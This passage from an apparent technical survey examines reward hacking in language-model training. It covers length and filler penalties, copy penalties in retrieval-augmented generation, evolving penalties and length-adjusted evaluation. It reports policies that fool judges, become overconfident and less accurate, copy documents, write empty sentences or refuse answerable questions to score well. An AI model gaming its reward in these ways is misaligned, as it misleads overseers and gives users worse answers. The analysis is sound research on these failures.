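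A stronger judge is usually called clean because it is far more capable than the policy and the policy didn't train on its scores directly. Both were true of GPT-OSS-120B, yet policies still fooled it. To be a clean measure, a judge also has to make different mistakes from the training judge. If the two make the same mistakes, the proxy gap can be close to zero while the answers are useless.

Choosing a judge from another company may make shared mistakes less likely, but the GPT-4.1 result does not test this, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Adding more judges does not rule out shared mistakes either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but judges that make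 the same mistakes would also agree often.

A judge can also be reliable for one policy and not for another. When GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench answers for Mahmoud and colleagues, it detected the decline from training with the weak judge. There it checked single answers against physicians' rubrics, whereas on Arena-Hard it chose between two answers without a rubric. A refusal earns little credit under a rubric that lists specific content, however well the refusal is argued. Even counting the answers that attempted the task would have revealed what Liu and colleagues' policy was doing.

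## Experiments that put concision and filler penalties into the reward

When a clean measure shows that a policy has learned to pad its answers, a developer can add a penalty for length or filler to the reward. Part of the clean measure then becomes part of the proxy, and training favours any change that avoids the penalty, including changes that make answers worse.

### Rewards made from length and other simple features

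Early experiments rewarded length instead of penalizing it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a score based only on answer length. Training on that score reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought over the starting model. This result alone doesn't show whether the longer answers really were better than the starting model's or whether the evaluation also favoured length.

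Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a proxy from several interpretable terms, including length, a penalty for repetition and relevance to the question. They trained policies on it and checked whether the score from a gold reward model rose along with the proxy. To match the gold score, the proxy had to reward relevant answers of sufficient length on open questions and consistency on questions with a definite answer. This was an early sign that a length term should vary with the prompt, although the gold model may itself have been biased toward long answers.

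### A fixed cost per token

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests the simplest penalty. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored its answers to general instructions. GRPO training ran for 600 steps on the reward

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{L}{100}$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and L is the answer's length in tokens. The penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each value.

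Eight points per 100 tokens is a large penalty. Deleting a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not sure about this, but I think" reduces the penalty by 0.8. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.8 means annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer about 69% of the time. The hedge would have to add at least 0.8 to the reward model's score to survive.

As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. But the model got worse in ways that a developer who checked only those two results would have missed. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 72% of the time without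 the penalty and 65% with it, where 50% would be chance.

The runs without a penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes rather than reinforcement learning in general. According to the paper, this happens because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to favour confident wording, so a length penalty adds to an existing pressure against hedging. This is bias substitution, in which training pressure moves from a penalized feature to another that the reward also favours.

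That explains the rise in confidence well, but the much larger loss of accuracy less well. A model trained to be brief might also skip steps it needed to reach the right answer. This would lower accuracy more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where a single letter is enough. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. The same paper analyses 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, the training runs showed no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

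A more careful correction can fail in a similar way. One published method estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and removes that trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested it on five reward models with AlpacaEval's prompts. With answers to all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation does not measure the bias that affects which answer a user sees.

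### A reward for both precision and recall

Ryu and colleagues penalized padding by its content. Their reward was the F-score of rubric recall and precision, where precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions from RubricHub and compared this reward with several others. GPT-5.4, which took no part in training, graded the results:

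| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Characters | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Recall with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Recall with new criteria at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
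| F1, judging necessity directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| F1, judging necessity by credit | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Training on recall alone nearly quadrupled the length of the answers and made them lose almost every comparison. With the full F1 reward, answers were 2.6 times shorter than that and won about seven times in ten, while keeping three quarters of the gain in recall. (The paper's abstract sets 68.0% and 74.1% against 10.6% and 22.1%, but those lower figures belong to OnlineRubrics, the method that adds new criteria at every step.)

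Telling the judge to penalize padding did very little. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric (third row of the table), one requiring that every part of the answer be needed and the other that every claim be correct. The answers still averaged 8,457 characters. A likely reason is that each criterion gets a single yes-or-no verdict for the whole answer. If an answer has twenty useless sentences, deleting one raises its precision but does not change the verdict, so the policy gets no credit for the improvement.

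GPT-5.4's precision scores are weak evidence of better answers because precision was part of the training reward. A different model did the grading, but it assessed much the same thing with the same rubrics. The win rate is more informative because the judge had no rubric. Even so, the judge's instructions came from Mahmoud and colleagues and stressed factual errors, which the F1 reward also penalizes.

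Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with another set of judging instructions. The model trained with the credit method won 84.8% of RubricHub comparisons, but the model trained with direct judgements of necessity rose from 44.0% under the first set to 84.6%. Another variant, which used precision criteria written in advance for each prompt, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, although its answers averaged 6,748 characters. Judges evidently tolerated long answers much better under the second set. The results from both sets support the claim that a precision term can produce answers that judges prefer to the starting model's, but those from the second give little reason to prefer the credit method to the simpler one. The paper omits the rewards based on recall alone from this comparison, so it is unclear how badly they would have done.

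The F-score reward also improved the win rate in science, with a smaller effect on length but a larger drop in recall. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions outside the training data, the win rate was 67.1% with the F-score reward and 16.1% with recall alone. Recall was 58.9% with the F-score reward and 64.4% with recall alone.

### Why these two penalties had different effects

A token penalty lowers the reward as much for a warning about a drug interaction as for a farewell of the same length, so the policy avoids the same penalty by deleting either. With a precision term, the effect of deleting a sentence depends on its content. If five of an answer's twelve correct sentences are necessary, deleting an unnecessary one raises precision from 0.42 to 0.45, while deleting a necessary one lowers it to 0.36 and may also lower recall.

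The precision term also tests whether sentences are correct, so a sentence fails if the policy removes a hedge and makes it false. The length-penalty experiment protected against this only to whatever extent the reward model's scores reflected accuracy.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The two studies used different policies, prompts and sources of reward. Ryu and colleagues did not measure confidence or accuracy on open trivia questions, so their model may have become overconfident without anyone noticing. Their definition of necessity still discourages some hedging. It doesn't penalize a hedge within a necessary sentence, but it counts a separate sentence admitting uncertainty as filler unless some criterion gives it credit. Training the same initial policy separately with each penalty, and measuring calibration after each run, would show how much of the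 difference comes from the penalty.

### Penalties that led to copying or empty sentences

A similar problem arises when a model must base its answer on retrieved documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Developers often train such models on faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this reward encourages copying. Let $s_a$ be the share of the model's own sentences that have support, $s_c$ the corresponding share for copied sentences, and ρ the fraction of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

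$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences nearly always have support, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$ and each additional copied sentence raises the reward. If $s_c$ is 95% and $s_a$ is 80%, an answer made entirely of copied sentences scores 0.95, while an answer with none scores 0.80.

The natural fix is to subtract a penalty for copied text that is just large enough to cancel this advantage, or 0.15 times the copied share in this example. Pham and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-9B, along with a KL penalty, and tested the models on ASQA, a set of open questions with retrieved passages:

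| Training reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Faithfulness, KL penalty | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Faithfulness, copy penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence here is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. It avoids the copy penalty because it isn't copied, and it almost certainly counts as supported, so it gets the full faithfulness reward. With the copy penalty, copying fell by more than two thirds, but the model refused most of the questions and gave fewer than half as many of the expected answers as before.

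Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it helps answer the question, and the documents support it. The update also compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question. This stops a copied sentence from sharing the credit for an otherwise good answer, as it would under ordinary GRPO.

On average across five question sets, the same model now copied 22% of its text, down from 28% before training. The share of empty sentences fell from 28% to 13%, and the model almost never refused. Its answers grew from 97 words to 109, and the share of its own sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. When the researchers removed the test for copying, the model copied a third of its text. Without the test for emptiness, its error rate on one set of expert questions doubled.

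They also measured the result with more than the training reward. The copy test uses a threshold, so a policy could learn to copy just under half the words in each sentence. They checked for this and found fewer sentences just below the threshold than in the starting model's answers. Two checkers that weren't used in training mostly confirmed the improvement in support. Human annotators read a Llama model's answers to 250 questions and found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

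The better-supported answers were not clearly better overall. In comparisons by two LLM judges, the trained models had win rates of 51% and 49% against the untrained ones. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The new reward also discourages refusal even when refusing is the right response. On questions that the documents don't answer, the judge preferred the starting model's refusals.

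A penalty meant to prevent one trick can encourage another. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models for retrieval-augmented generation on low-compute word-matching scores that imitate the criteria LLM judges use. The experiment crossed a format penalty with a cleaning step over six matched seeds. With the format penalty, the models copied the documents word for word at a rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. One plausible cause is that text from a published paper is already well formatted, so copying it safely avoids the penalty while still matching the documents' words.

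The copying lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers. When only answers that the policy stated itself were counted, policies from the pipeline's own training program were right 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the starting model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge of faithfulness would still have rated the copied text highly. The harm depended on where the copied text appeared. If the policy gave its answer first and copied afterwards, the answer remained correct and the reader had more text to ignore. Policies that repeated the question inside tags also kept their accuracy.

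### Answers that the judge could not score

Nagori also found that RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic judge that compares an answer's claims with the documents, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the starting model's answers to the same questions. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many of the policy's answers, and training changes which ones it leaves out.

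Suppose a trained policy averages 0.95 on its scored answers, but 35% of its answers have no score. Its true average would be 0.62 if every missing score were 0, and 0.97 if every one were 1. Suppose also the starting model averages 0.85 with 5% of scores missing, so its true average lies between 0.81 and 0.86. The trained policy appears to lead by 0.10, but it could be ahead by as much as 0.16 or behind by as much as 0.24.

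A researcher should at least report the share of missing scores next to the average. Setting missing scores to zero is simple, but it treats a technical failure by the judge as a bad answer. Reading a sample of the unscored answers is better, since it shows what the policy did to produce them. Missing scores also affect the proxy gap. Both of its averages must cover the same answers, so if the clean measure has no score for a third of them, the gap describes only the other two thirds.

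### Accurate answers with less in them

Shortening an answer is also an easy way to avoid mistakes. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for long answers was

$$r = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

An LLM splits the answer into claims and checks them, and $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 only if every claim has support. The format penalty applies to meaningless repetition or garbled text. Despite its name, the density penalty discourages brevity. It is 1 for an answer that covers the question with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some additional information, and 0 for a rich, comprehensive answer.

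The penalty for brevity was too small to outweigh the rule that an answer earns reward only if every claim in it is correct. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with fifteen claims 21% of the time. Even after the full 0.2 penalty, the short answer has a higher expected reward than the long one, 0.39 against 0.21.

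The trained models wrote less. On the FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, Qwen3-4B fell from 8.5 claims per answer to 4.2, while the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47% to 79%. A larger model, MiMo-7B, fell from 14.2 claims per answer to 5.4, while its share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35% to 79%.

Refusals complicate these figures. On short factual questions, the reward was 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and the models carried the habit of declining over to long answers. On FactScore, which asks for biographies, the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the questions. The share of answers scored as fully correct rose from 5% to 44%, but the benchmark counts a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims. Refusals could therefore account for about three quarters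 of the rise. The average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but if that average includes refusals, the biographies the model did write averaged about 11 claims.

Results on short questions show more clearly whether a model knows more or only guesses less. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. It had learned to guess less but knew no more than before. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

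Some of this caution is useful. A person who asks for a biography is better off with an honest refusal than with an invented career. The caution becomes evasive when the model leaves out facts it could state correctly or declines questions it could answer. Neither precision nor a count of claims can distinguish the two cases. A researcher could check how often the starting model correctly answered the questions that the trained model refused. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried three ways of restoring detail to the answers and found trade-offs in all of them.

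### Penalties written during training

The penalties so far were fixed before training began, so they could target only the tricks that their designers had thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties as new tricks appear. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, together with their reward scores and labels showing which ones the update will encourage. If it sees a suspicious habit among the encouraged answers, it describes the habit as a new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

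$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j$$

where $B_t$ is the list at step t and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit j. When none of the sampled answers shows a habit any longer, its penalty leaves the list.

They tested the method on counselling conversations and short stories, using reward models trained on human preferences. A separate benchmark for each task served as the clean measure. In this table, "late average" covers steps 150 to 200:

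| Task and reward | Reward model score, late average | Benchmark, best step | Benchmark, late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark result peaked and then fell. Adding the penalties lowered the reward model's score somewhat and largely prevented this fall. The average benchmark results late in training with penalties were higher than the best result without them, so stopping the runs without penalties early would not have achieved as much.

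Many of the habits would be hard to spot in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before its answer, even though this reasoning was not given to the reward model. By the end of the story run, 59% of the reasoning texts named the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, up from 1% at the start.

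The method acts only after a habit has appeared. Replies starting with "Okay" became more common under the evolving penalties, just as they had without them, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. Common habits also persisted at low rates. At the end of counselling training, replies contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four for the policy trained on the reward model alone.

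That last comparison is weak evidence about quality, since only one of the two policies had been trained to avoid the habits on the list. The benchmark is better evidence, but it was not fully independent of the penalties either. GLM 5.2, the language model that proposed them, also judged the main counselling results, so it could have favoured responses for lacking the faults it had identified during training. Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with Kimi-K3, a model from another company, and the late averages were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without. That difference of 0.46 nearly matches the 0.45 found with GLM 5.2, so the overlap does not explain the improvement.

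They also tried to repair the reward model itself. They paired high-scoring answers that had none of the listed habits with answers that had them, using the same prompts, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples. The reward model's accuracy on its test set went from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the repaired model still improved on the benchmark at first and then got worse, mostly through habits not on the first list.

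### Replacing a term after it enters the reward

Once developers put a term into the reward, it no longer provides independent evidence about the trained policy. It still shows whether training achieved the target. Answers got shorter under the token penalty, and the copied share fell under the copy penalty. But a rise in the term cannot show that answers improved, because it would rise just as much if the policy had found a shortcut. Developers need a measure outside the reward to check for improvement.

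Using a new grader for the same measure catches only the mistakes that the training grader makes and the new one does not. In the experiments by Ryu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 could catch such mistakes in precision, but either grader would count a useful sentence as unnecessary if the rubric left it out. Measuring something different can catch more problems. Accuracy on open questions revealed the harm from the token penalty, and the number of expected answers found revealed the harm from the copy penalty, even though the penalized feature itself looked better than before in both cases.

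The replacement benchmark also loses some independence if developers use it to make choices. Picking the training step with the best benchmark result is a mild form of best-of-n selection, with the benchmark as the proxy. This slightly inflates the "best step" figures for the evolving penalties, so the late averages are a fairer comparison. If the same benchmark had also guided the choice of penalty weight, a fair test of the finished policy would need prompts and a judge that weren't used for either choice.

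## How well concision and filler scores match human judgement

Using a concision or filler term is based on the assumption that people would rather read an answer without the extra text. The human checks in the earlier experiments don't test this assumption. In CHERRL's check and in the comparison of Mahmoud and colleagues' judge panel with experts, people graded answers against a rubric, and their grades don't show which answer they would have chosen.

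### When people choose the longer answer

People often pick the longer of two answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two replies to their own message, hides which models wrote them, and asks which reply is better. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

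The longer replies may have won because they contained more or came from better models. Scale AI fitted a regression that controls for each model's strength, and longer replies still won more often. Replies that took longer to load also won more often in this regression. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that the regression may have left out some other cause. Few people want to wait, so the loading-time result is a reason for caution about the length result too.

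Length also predicts what people choose better than it predicts what is correct. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models and LLM judges on 16,038 choices by Arena users. One baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, presumably just picks the longer answer. On hard prompts it matched users' choices 59.8% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the best set of LLM judges and 59.3% for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On questions with checkable answers its average accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and on programming problems it was 31%. The two test sets contain different questions and answers from different models, so the comparison is rough.

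In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. This fits the idea that people value added content and dislike padding, although the raters did not compare padded and unpadded versions of the same text.

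In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers and had crowdworkers, experts and LLMs compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Scoring each aspect separately made the LLMs' evaluations more accurate on facts but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

A rating of a single reply misses problems that appear later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated chats in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. For the same model and instruction, chats with longer replies had worse results on five of the six kinds of task. One suggested reason is that longer replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion in later turns. Alternatively, models may write more once they are already confused.

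### Errors and repetition that raters miss

Human ratings can be wrong about filler as well as about facts. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 texts themselves. This table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

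| Style requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, but the researchers found almost the most errors there. The crowdworkers also missed most of the repetition in assertive and complex writing. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per style, so a figure of 10.5% represents about six texts, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. The gap in factual errors is large enough to hold despite both problems, but the repetition figures are less certain.

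Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Raters may have liked the confident tone, or good answers may have sounded more confident. In a separate analysis of errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

These results suggest that when a filler detector and a human rater disagree about fluent, confident text, the rater may have missed real repetition. The results also suggest that crowdworkers could miss the harm described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate.

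### Whether LLM judges favour length more than people do

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices with those in an existing collection of paired conversations, each labelled by one person. People leaned towards the longer option. GPT-4 usually agreed when the person had chosen the longer conversation and agreed much less when the person had chosen the shorter one. The paper defines verbosity bias as the difference in error rates:

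$$\text{bias} = P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

A judge that always picks the longer option scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

These figures probably overstate how much the models differ from people. Suppose two people each pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. When the first person picks the shorter answer, the second disagrees 60% of the time, and when the first picks the longer one, the second disagrees 40% of the time. The second person therefore scores 0.2 despite having the same preference as the first. Saito and colleagues had only one human label per pair, so they could not measure how a second person would have scored.

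*AudioJudge* (2025) reduces this problem by using pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, with one answer at least five tokens longer than the other. All the judges, which were models that listen to the answers, favoured the longer ones by a statistically significant margin. The bias had little effect on the ranking of models, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular model benefited. It could matter more in GRPO training, where the answers in a group come from one policy and are often about equally good.

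The most direct test changes an answer's length but keeps the content the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three LLM judges favoured the longer answers, with bias scores of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. The paper also used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete one cut to about 40% of its length. The same judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these cases, so they could recognize missing content even though they rewarded filler.

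The experiment used only LLM judges. Showing people the same 50 padded pairs would test whether they dislike filler, as a filler term assumes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), human annotators rated verbosity from 1 to 5, relative to the length the prompt called for. But their instructions allow a 5 for either repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so the ratings are useful for checking a concision term but cannot show whether people dislike filler.

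### Adjusting for length instead of penalizing it

A penalty treats extra length as a cost. Statistical adjustment instead estimates how much length affected the choices and removes that effect.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline model. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

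$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{L_m - L_b}{\text{std}(L_m - L_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and L is the length of an answer. The θ terms measure the strength of each model, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the other, further length has little effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues keep the fitted parameters, set the two lengths equal so that the middle term is zero, and average the predictions over all the instructions.

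Take the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline, and it won 15.8% of comparisons. With the length difference set to zero, its win rate was 30.2%. To see the arithmetic, treat all 805 comparisons as one typical comparison. A win rate of 15.8% corresponds to a total of −1.67 inside σ, and 30.2% corresponds to −0.84. The length term must therefore be about −0.83:

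$$\sigma(-0.84 - 0.83) = 0.158, \qquad \sigma(-0.84 + 0) = 0.302$$

About half of this model's deficit, measured this way, came from the length term.

The length adjustment made the score harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers may still have scored below 50% because they left something out, or because the regression did not remove all the bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

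Adjusting for length also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's users liked longer answers too, so the closer match suggests that the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than they did, but it cannot show that either ranking is free of length bias.

A length adjustment can itself be exploited. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% by adding a mild restriction on φ.

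### Arena's style control

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that then ran Arena added style features to its Bradley–Terry model. The feature for length is the relative difference

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

so a gap of 20 tokens matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Similar features count headings, bold text and lists. Each feature gets a coefficient, and the ranking uses only the model strengths that remain.

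The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the formatting features were each 0.031 or less. If LMSYS scaled the length feature to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 56% of the time. This small advantage affects thousands of votes, so it can change a ranking considerably. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

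Arena still uses style control in 2026, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry ending it overall up to late October. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. According to the changelog, Arena returned its search ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affects search votes differently. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats: a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies.

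Length-controlled AlpacaEval and style control both assume that length is not itself part of quality. If a model's answers are longer because it always adds a useful safety warning, the regression can attribute to length some wins that the warning produced, and so lower the model's rank. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The adjustment can also penalize padding too little, because it removes the advantage padding gives with a judge but, unlike a concision penalty, subtracts nothing for the reader's wasted time.

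### Predicting the human benefit of selecting on a proxy

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) estimate in advance whether selecting for a given score will give people better answers. Their method uses texts that have a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. They tested it on existing ratings of summaries, machine translations and short stories. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy, and the average of the other people's ratings was the human score. Another test used GPT-4o's ratings of summaries as the proxy.

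They model selection as a gradual change in weights. Every text starts with the same weight. If text i has proxy score $r_i$, its weight under selection of strength t is

$$\pi_t(i) = \frac{e^{t r_i}}{\sum_k e^{t r_k}}$$

As t grows, the weight moves to texts with high proxy scores. The KL divergence d between the new weights and the equal ones measures how far selection has gone. The human gain is the weighted average of the human scores minus their plain average. For small d,

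$$\text{gain}(d) \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}, \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

where J is the human score, $\bar J$ is J minus its average, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy, and Z is the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A is large when texts that score well on the proxy also get high human ratings. B describes how the curve bends. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to level off as selection tightens.

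For example, if A is 0.7 and B is −0.5, the predicted gain at d = 0.025 is 0.111 − 0.0125, or about 0.10. At d = 0.10, it is 0.221 − 0.05, or about 0.17. If B were zero, quadrupling d would double the gain.

In each test, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. These are the results at d = 0.10, the strongest selection in the main test. The rating scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

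| Texts and proxy | Average human gain | Average error, A and B | Average error, A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The average error was between 4% and 17% of the gain. A prediction that used the spread of the ratings but not the link between proxy and human scores did much worse. With GPT-4o as the proxy, its average error was 0.151, more than twice the gain itself. Standard curve-fitting methods predicted about as well as the formula. Adding B reduced the average error but helped in only 56% to 67% of individual splits, so the estimate of B is worth reporting with its uncertainty.

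The test covers only very weak selection, up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Picking the better of two answers already gives about 0.19. The texts used for estimating and testing could also share prompts and source models, so the errors might be larger on new prompts.

The method predicted gains poorly when Choi and colleagues tested it on real training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give answers that one reward model scored highly, and used a second reward model in place of human judgement. The actual gain was 0.021, about half of what the same amount of reweighting would have achieved. The average prediction error was 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. No people rated the trained model's answers.

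The main experiments did not use a concision or filler score as the proxy, but a developer could. With two human ratings for each of a few hundred answers, the developer could use the sign of A to tell whether mild selection against filler raises or lowers those ratings. The raters' mistakes, including their trust in confident writing, would still affect the estimate.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

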